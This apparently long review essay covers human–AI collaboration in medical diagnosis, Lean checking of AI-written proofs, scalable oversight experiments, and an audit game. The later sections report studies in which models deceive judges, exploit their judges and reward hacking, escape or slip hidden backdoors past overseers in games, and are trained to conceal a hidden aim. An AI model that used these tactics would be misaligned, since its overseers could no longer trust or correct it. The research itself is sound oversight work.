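| Everett and colleagues, AI first | GPT-4, designed workflow | 75% | 85% | 87% |
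| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5, fixed suggestions | 37% | 58% | 77% |
| *RareLens* | RareLens | 0.8% | 10% | 21% |

The scores are comparable only within each row, except for the GPT-4 trials, which used the same cases, so a larger gap with GPT-5 does not show that doctors have become worse at using models. But stronger models have not solved the problem. Doctors now gain more from the model's help than they did in the first trial, but the model alone still does better, as it did on average in the experiments across many tasks.

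The doctor's skill can still matter. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic doctors diagnosed 40 cases before and after seeing suggestions from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-level doctors and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. The senior doctors stayed about 15 points ahead, although both groups used the same model and process.

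Training may help doctors use a model well, but the evidence for this is indirect. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 doctors, all trained in AI. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, those who could use a model scored 71%, and those who could not scored 43%. The gain was much larger than in the first GPT-4 trial, but without an untrained group for comparison, it is unclear how much the training contributed.

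### From written cases to clinics

A vignette leaves out much of a doctor's work, since someone has already examined the patient, chosen the tests and decided which facts to include. Real medical records are closer to practice. Brodeur and colleagues tested a model on the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston, and two doctors judged the diagnoses without knowing whether they came from the model or a doctor, according to JMIR, a medical publisher. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the model was right in 67% of cases and the doctors in 50% to 55%. The study did not measure whether patients recover sooner when their doctors use the model.

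The largest study of a model in everyday use took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the clinical officers' notes during each visit. OpenAI funded the study, and some of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda.

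In an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to request advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct suggestions. The new version ran automatically whenever a clinician finished an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. It responded in one of three ways:

- Green meant that it had found no problem, and the clinician saw only a check mark.
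- Yellow meant a moderate concern, which the clinician could choose to read.
- Red meant a possible serious error, and the clinician had to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

The clinician still made every decision. The red alerts resemble the safety-net warnings in the German screening study.

Penda put a lot of work into the tool's timing and alert thresholds. In early tests, the tool checked the record only when the patient was about to leave for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and was reluctant to take it back. The tool also gave too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history at first, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

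### The effect of how Penda introduced the tool

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and 108 independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 of those visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Judging from the published figures, diagnostic errors occurred in about 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49% with it and 57% without it.

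Results were weaker in the first month, when clinicians had received training but Penda did little else to encourage them to use the tool. Treatment errors were 4% lower and diagnostic errors 6% lower, and both differences could be due to chance. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, much the same as in the other group, where the tool ran in the background without showing its alerts.

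Penda then asked respected colleagues at each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with unresolved red alerts fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. The model was the same throughout, so the drop looks like a large effect of process.

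During the first month, Penda also improved the prompts and fixed delays that had kept alerts from appearing in time. It did not randomly assign clinicians to receive coaching, so the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software or more practice.

Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and hardly changed in the other group. However, the median visit took longer with the tool, at 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

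These results measure the quality of records more directly than the quality of care. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and a fuller record may earn a better rating even if the patient receives the same treatment. The physicians who rated the records often disagreed about whether there had been an error. When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance.

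### Outcomes in patients

A later trial at Penda, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), used patient outcomes as its main measure. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The two groups saw different numbers of patients at each clinic. After adjusting for this and for differences between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

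The written records did improve again. Experts were more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had used the tool. The trial would have looked like a clear success without the data on patients.

The effect on patients may have been weak partly because clinicians often did not follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Nobody has tested whether stronger encouragement would have improved patients' health.

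Neither Penda study can show synergy, because a model that only reads notes can't examine a patient, so it has no comparable score of its own. The tool may matter most in rare cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits it with helping her find signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A missed defect might not count as a treatment failure within 14 days, and deaths and hospital admissions were too rare in the trial to compare reliably. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

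## Checking mathematics written by AI

When a doctor and a language model disagree about a diagnosis, the doctor has to judge which is right, and in the trials doctors often kept a wrong answer. Mathematicians can avoid this problem because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 works. Similarly, finding a proof may take years, but once every step is written out, a checker far less able than the author can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

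In ordinary proofs, mathematicians leave out steps that they expect other experts to fill in, so a reader needs some of the author's knowledge. Nobody can personally verify every result they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck". The problem gets worse when AI writes proofs faster than specialists can read them.

### How a proof assistant works

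A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says he uses Lean mainly for Mathlib, its large library of already checked mathematics. He also gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model formalise their own papers.

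The process has four steps:

1. A person or an AI writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, using definitions from Mathlib or adding new ones.
2. A person or an AI writes the proof in the same language.
3. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems by the rules of logic.
4. People confirm that the formal statement says what the theorem was meant to say.

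A proof that the sum of two even numbers is even starts from the definition of an even number as twice some whole number. It writes the two numbers as 2k and 2m, then rewrites 2k + 2m as 2(k + m), which is also twice a whole number. The kernel checks the definition and the rewriting. If the author had written 2(k − m), no rule would justify the step and the kernel would reject the proof.

Lean's kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that at the start-up Axiom, a model translates a problem into Lean and writes the proof, a separate checker verifies every step, and mathematicians then write an explanation. People can also use Lean to verify a proof they don't fully understand, as Johan Commelin and his team did after the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged others in 2020 to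 formalise one of his theorems. Scholze still had small doubts about the proof, and the team verified it with only minor corrections.

With this process, nobody has to weigh their own opinion of a step against the machine's, which is the judgement that went wrong in many of the medical studies. A mathematician who doubts a formal proof has to find a fault in the statement or in the checking software.

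### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The fourth step still depends on people. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line formal version that makes this claim about all natural numbers. In Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false. An AI asked to settle it could prove it false, and the kernel would correctly accept that proof. Someone who did not read the formal statement closely might then announce that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

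An expert would notice the mistake in those two lines at once, but other statements are much longer. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, because the library lacks some of the definitions. Axiom has also produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the building blocks of finite groups. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem says, including definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that belong to no general family. In November 2026, the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

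The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. If the definition of one sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and no proof could pass. But this reasoning only works for mistakes that make a statement false. If a definition were too broad, the theorem would become easier to prove, and the kernel would not detect the mistake.

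### Trusting the check itself

The kernel is itself software, so it can have bugs. De Moura writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding them. Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. They now supply four additional kernels so users can check the same proof with more than one.

A second kernel helps only if it does not share the first one's bugs. Overlapping errors cause the same problem when people and machines review together. One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, assuming the underlying set theory contains none. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still let a false proof through, so the kernel's developer, Joachim Breitner, used AI to translate the kernel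 into another programming language. The same bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

Some people also worried that an AI might exploit a kernel bug instead of finding a real proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent try this unless asked. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used his kernel to check it.

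Running the check usually takes few computing resources. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. However, when Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of code, the writer of the Xena post ran out of memory trying to check it. He told Anthropic he could not vouch for the work until he had seen the check succeed, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Outsiders may therefore need help from a proof's author to check the largest proofs.

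### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. About 45% of all the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but none of the three withdrawn ones did.

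The three withdrawals are weak evidence for formal checking because they all came from one error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no code, so a single error unrelated to formal checking would have been slightly more likely than not to fall among them. A better reason to trust the checked results is that the kernel rejects any step that depends on a wrong sign.

A manuscript that comes with Lean code may still have an unchecked main theorem. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of them (13%) the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and seems to have released some formalisations before they were complete. For example, one manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question that had been open since 1960. Its code proves one of the paper's corollaries, which is an impressive result but not the main one. An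 error elsewhere in such a manuscript could go undetected even though everything in the Lean code is correct.

Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete formal proof at 42%. Four days after the release, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November mathematicians still had not checked this systematically, though the Xena post gives no reason to expect mismatches.

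Lean can direct human attention much as the AI's risk scores did in the Swedish screening trial. When a manuscript's Lean code proves its main theorem, specialists can concentrate on the statement and its definitions, which leaves them more time for manuscripts without code, where someone has to check every step. Unlike a risk score, which gives only a probability, a formal proof that passes Lean's kernel proves its formal statement, barring bugs in the software.

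### The Yang–Mills review

Reading the statement can itself take weeks of expert work. In 1954 the physicists Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that later became central to particle physics. One version describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists used its quantum form for decades without a proof that it was mathematically well defined. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems. The other half, known as the mass gap, is to prove that the lightest particle in the theory has a mass above zero.

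OpenAI gave the proof to five outside experts, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, instead of publishing it. The experts acted as "shepherds" for the result and withheld the proof while they checked it. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) lists their tasks as understanding the proof, verifying it, explaining it to others, checking its citations and deciding how to release the material. The written version ran to 1,147 pages, according to Lausson's *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

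The committee started with the Lean proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's members describe checking whether the definitions and problem statement matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal proof agreed with the written one. They later wrote that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

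Douglas and colleagues found that OpenAI's first formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it described was Yang–Mills theory. Similarly, someone might claim to have found a prime number above 100 but formally prove only that the number is odd. The proof may be flawless, but 105 is also odd, and it is not prime. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. This established that the proof was about Yang–Mills theory, so the theory's existence is proved.

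Nobody on the committee had been able to construct the theory. They needed to know what a Yang–Mills theory is and which properties would distinguish it from something similar. That takes a lot of knowledge, but much less than finding the proof, so even the part of the review that needed experts was easier than the work under review.

The committee also found that the submission did not properly credit the earlier human work behind its construction. Its members concluded that a short, fixed delay before release is useful because the material can then be published with an account of what it does and does not establish. But mathematicians had pressed them to publish, and they accepted that a group that reviews results should not set its own policy on delays. On 25 November they released all their remaining material, marked it as unassessed, and included the problems they already knew of.

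### Importance, credit and understanding

A proof can pass the kernel even if its author takes credit for someone else's idea, because the kernel checks only the logic. Mathematicians had complained about this before the Yang–Mills review. In June 2026 the Leiden Declaration warned that AI companies were bypassing peer review and threatening the integrity of proof and attribution, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. In August, experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results, as Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. Someone who knows the literature has to settle a dispute like this, because the proof's correctness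 isn't evidence for either side.

A kernel also can't check whether a theorem is worth proving. That is an open-ended judgement, like whether an AI model is safe to release, and it may depend on what others do with the result decades later. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he argues in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that mathematicians who understood the ideas behind them could use those ideas to do many new things, some of practical value.

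That understanding may come slowly for some of the manuscripts. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Lean code does not necessarily help such a reader, since it can contain every step of a proof without explaining why anyone would try them. Seven specialists in formal proof welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), but warn that a badly run one would probably do lasting damage.

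AI also lets people submit papers they don't understand. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, gives this as a reason for its experimental rules in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026). Each author may submit at most five papers, all submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and an author must explain each paper in a video. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Despite the limit, the public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, while the two previous editions had drawn about 800.

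An author can submit a correct proof without being able to explain it. The rules address this weakness, which a formal proof would not fix. Publishing names gives authors a reason to avoid embarrassing themselves, and a video gives reviewers some evidence of what an author understands, but an author could read out an explanation written by an AI. Live questions about why the proof works, or where it would fail if one assumption changed, would be harder to prepare for, though reviewers would need to understand the paper well enough to ask them.

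## Experiments in which people and AI judge AI answers

A proof checker can verify a formal proof, but no such program exists for most answers from language models. Developers still have to judge those answers, partly because models learn from the judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people score or compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Raters who miss a mistake reward it. If they can't check a long program or a summary of unfamiliar research, the model may learn to give answers that look right to them, whether or not they are.

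Scalable oversight is the problem of how people can supervise a model that knows more or can do more than they can. In most proposed solutions, an AI helps the rater, so the rating is also a joint review by a person and an AI. To test such a process, researchers use questions with known answers and hide the answers from the raters until they have decided.

### Early experiments with assistants and critics

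In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried the simplest process, in which people chat with an unreliable assistant and then decide. The assistant was an early Anthropic model. Participants answered exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many specialist subjects, and questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with only five minutes for each. On both tasks, the model should do better than the participants but worse than experts.

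| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the model alone by about 10 points, which is clear synergy. They worked out their own methods, much as the amateurs of 2005 had learned to question their chess engines. Some asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. Others asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions, so that the model's earlier answer could not affect the next one. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

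The experiment was small, with 100 questions per condition and results from four people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group, who scored 84% or 89% without help and so did not need the model. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real raters would not. Even when their combined vote on an exam question showed the highest confidence the scale allowed, it was wrong 19% of the time.

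Two years later, OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out problems in code written by ChatGPT, and tested it on real training material (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). To create an answer key, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe them. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience programming in Python, reviewed the code without help and took about 50 minutes per example. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On code with natural errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

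In the joint process, contractors started from CriticGPT's draft and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments but seldom added any. The teams' critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than critiques by people working alone. People therefore contributed mainly by filtering out false alarms. McAleese and colleagues could also make CriticGPT more cautious, but it then missed more real problems. The teams balanced thoroughness against false alarms better than CriticGPT did at any setting.

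The models in both studies are now obsolete. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 81% on a hard selection of questions from the same reading test, while a majority vote of unaided people scored 61%. Newer experiments involve hundreds of raters and often include a rule for deciding which answers people need to check.

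### Dividing fact-checks by the AI's confidence

The most detailed of these experiments comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, collected 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini had given to real users. Three specially trained raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, and their majority verdict became the answer key. The process worked as follows:

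1. An AI rater split the sentence into factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, and rated each claim and then the whole sentence.
2. It did this 50 times. The researchers discarded attempts in the wrong format and took the majority rating of the rest.
3. The AI's confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the majority. If it was above 62%, the AI's rating stood.
4. Otherwise, several people checked the sentence, and their majority rating stood.

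For example, if a sentence was rated accurate in 20 of 33 valid attempts, the confidence would be 61% and the sentence would go to people. Only 280 sentences (15%) went to people.

| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Cases divided, people unaided | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| Cases divided, people shown evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

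As in the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, dividing the cases produced synergy even though the AI was better overall. People were 11 points more accurate than the AI on 15% of the sentences, so giving them those sentences raised total accuracy by 1.6 points. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the measured gain may be slightly too high, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

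### Help that people could use well

Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of help on the uncertain sentences, each with a separate group of raters, and compared them with no help. Some groups saw only the AI's search results, with or without selected quotations. Others also saw the AI's reasoning, ratings or confidence. Only the search results with quotations clearly improved average accuracy.

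| What raters saw | When the AI's rating was right | When it was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and ratings | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

These are individual raters' scores, so they are lower than the majority-vote scores above. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and is not itself published.

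Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and ratings relied on them too much. They did very well when the AI was right but worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the AI's rating and confidence also over-relied on it, though less. This happened even though the researchers had warned everyone that the AI could be mistaken. In a further test, a bonus for accuracy did not fix the over-reliance.

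Raters could check the quotations and draw their own conclusions. The AI's marks on mammograms may have helped radiologists in a similar way.

The benefit did not last into a later round, when the unaided individual accuracy of raters from the same pool on all the sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Showing them quotations no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the full output with the AI's ratings and confidence made them less accurate. Dividing the cases still helped, with an accuracy of 90.3% when people worked unaided. Some of the raters who contributed to the 91.3% result had also taken part before, so practice may explain part of the gain attributed to evidence in the table.

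### Less success on other tasks

Follow-up studies have found it hard to repeat this success outside fact-checking. Xu and colleagues tried a similar division on 1,586 questions, which included difficult science problems, long texts and tests of whether someone was being deceptive. The division raised accuracy from 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

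On the questions where the model was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28% to 38%, about the same as the model's own. They improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions. Breaking questions into smaller parts helped with fact-finding and reading but not with detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered what a conversation was about but not whether the speaker was misleading anyone.

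In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied judgements that safety work requires, such as whether an AI agent's plan is dangerous or a model is lying. They selected 3,957 questions that were hard for models but had reliable answers. A majority vote of three unaided people was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always chose correctly between the two would have scored 78.0%.

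None of that potential gain materialised on average. The researchers tested 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and reviewers, and for each one kept the choosing rule that did best on the test. Even with this generous selection, the average result was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model. Choosing was hard because Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 73% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

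Help from the AI also made people worse at catching its errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 37% of the time, but people who had seen its three best answers were right 21% of the time. A process in which Google's Gemini broke the task into parts and filled in most of the answers had a similar effect. People's overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on questions the model got right. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would not notice that reviewers were missing more of the model's errors.

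Unaided people recognised 90% of the unsafe agent plans, while people given the two kinds of help recognised 81% and 85%. Shi and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the conditions, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap. Neither kind of help was limited to evidence, unlike the help that succeeded at Google DeepMind. Shi and colleagues call evidence-only help a promising option to test next.

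### Advisers that may lie

The chess teams of 2005 could assume that bad advice from an engine such as Shredder was a mistake, not an attempt to make them lose. A model under review could be trying to mislead its reviewers, and the methods that worked for the teams might then fail.

Some chess players have tried this in "deception chess". A weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets suggestions from several advisers who are stronger still, but some of them secretly want the player to lose. *Deception Chess* describes a game against the engine Komodo 12 in which the player had one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. Someone else assigned the roles at random and told only the advisers.

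When two of the three advisers are lying, following the majority is a bad rule, because the liars can agree on a losing move. The player has to judge the arguments, which is difficult when every adviser understands the game better. Chess gives the player some feedback, since a bad suggestion may lose a piece within a few moves, whereas a rater who approves a misleading answer may never find out. A few games between volunteers can't measure how well people detect lies, but they show that a test would need advisers who know more than the player, hidden motives, and no independent way to look up the answer.

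Larger experiments use a similar set-up called consultancy, in which one AI adviser argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes earlier work in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers, which made the judges less accurate.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner, so each system can win by exposing the other's errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with advice from a single AI. Its experiments had 507 human judges in total. The judges chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read an exchange written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised their accuracy from 41% to 58%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

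The improvement is smaller than it looks because the judges in the debate group started nine points below the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy of 58% on a two-option question would also be far too low for an important decision. Combining several judges by weighted voting raised accuracy to 65%.

Debate had mixed results for AI judges. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be due to chance. When groups of similar AI judges discussed a case, outnumbered judges gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

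Debate did not help the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind, who scored 65% with it and 67% without. They could search the web themselves, and they may have ignored the long arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by contrast, judges of claims about COVID-19 had only the debaters' arguments. This fits the pattern that Carro and colleagues describe in earlier research, where debate helped most when the debaters had information the judge lacked.

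Developers can also train models through debate, which gives the debaters practice against their judge. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which this training reduced reward hacking, meaning that a model earns a high score without doing what its developer wanted. In another experiment, accuracy in mathematics improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

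### Machines that make the same mistakes

The chess teams also compared several engines, which helps only if the engines go wrong in different positions. Developers who use one model to check another rely on the same assumption. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested it with a measure of similarity that allows for the fact that two accurate models will often agree anyway:

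similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two models each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how much probability it puts on each option.

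The researchers had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. But on a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. Developers therefore can't remove this bias just by stopping models from judging their own answers.

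Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, a second AI reviewer will catch fewer of the first one's errors as both improve. The models in that comparison are old, but results on the 2026 safety questions were consistent with this finding. The correlation between the errors of Sonnet and Gemini was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and either model. On those questions, pairing a model with an unaided person worked better than pairing it with another model, at least for someone who knew which of the two to believe.

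Differences between models matter in training too. Goel and colleagues used weaker models to supervise stronger ones, training larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already specialised in the task. The larger models improved from 75% to 83% on average, passing the smaller models' 79%. They gained most where the two models had made different mistakes before training.

### How much a weaker overseer can achieve

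The most direct estimates of how far a process can make up for a gap in strength come from Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. Every model played both roles against the others and received a separate rating for each, using the formula that chess players use:

overseer's chance of success = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of the overseen − rating of the overseer) / 400))

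Engels and colleagues then measured how these ratings rise with a model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. A model with a 400-point lead there should win about 10 of every 11 votes. They used the fitted curves to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points stronger.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
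|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden opponent in a group discussion | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The much higher figure for debate isn't directly comparable with the other three, because a judge guessing at random would get 50% in debate, while random play would almost never succeed in the other games.

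These estimates already assume the best version of nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of the next, and so on up to the strongest. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a direct check works 30% of the time. Two smaller steps that each work 60% of the time will both succeed 36% of the time, which is better. If each step works only 50% of the time, the chain succeeds 25% of the time and the direct check is better.

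Each game's rules also affected who benefited from greater ability. In Debate and Wargames, greater ability helped the overseer but barely helped its opponent. In Backdoor Code, it helped the overseen model more than the overseer. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from each increase in ability. This supports improving the process, but at a gap of 400 points, even the best chain of checks failed most of the time in three of the four games.

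The percentages are not forecasts for real systems, because the games are much simpler than real oversight and the estimates depend on straight lines fitted to the models of early 2025. All the overseers were models, so the study did not test whether adding a person would help. The overseen models tried to win because they were instructed to, and a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently.

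## Audits of models with planted flaws

In an auditing game, researchers train a flaw into a model, train the model to hide it, and ask auditors who don't know what the flaw is to find it. In those oversight games, researchers instead instruct the model to misbehave. Real pre-release audits are hard to score because when one finds nothing, nobody knows whether the model is sound or the audit was too weak. In an auditing game, researchers know what the flaw is, so they can count how often each way of auditing finds it.

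### Four teams and a hidden aim

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025 and described it in "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives". The planted aim involved reward models, which score a model's answers during training in place of human raters. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the researchers taught a version of Claude that reward models had 52 biases, all invented, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained it to give answers that such reward models would score highly, whether or not users wanted them, and then to conceal this aim when asked.

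To win, a team had to find the aim behind dozens of unrelated habits. An auditor might notice that the model had put chocolate in an unlikely recipe without guessing why. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) later rebuilt the model using Meta's Llama 3.3 and checked that it had learned more than a list of habits. They left five biases out of the training examples, and the model still exploited them after seeing only documents that described them.

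Four research teams investigated the original model. Three had its weights and a sample of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send the model messages through an API (an interface for software developers) and failed despite extensive efforts. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, told VentureBeat that such audits took teams "a few days".

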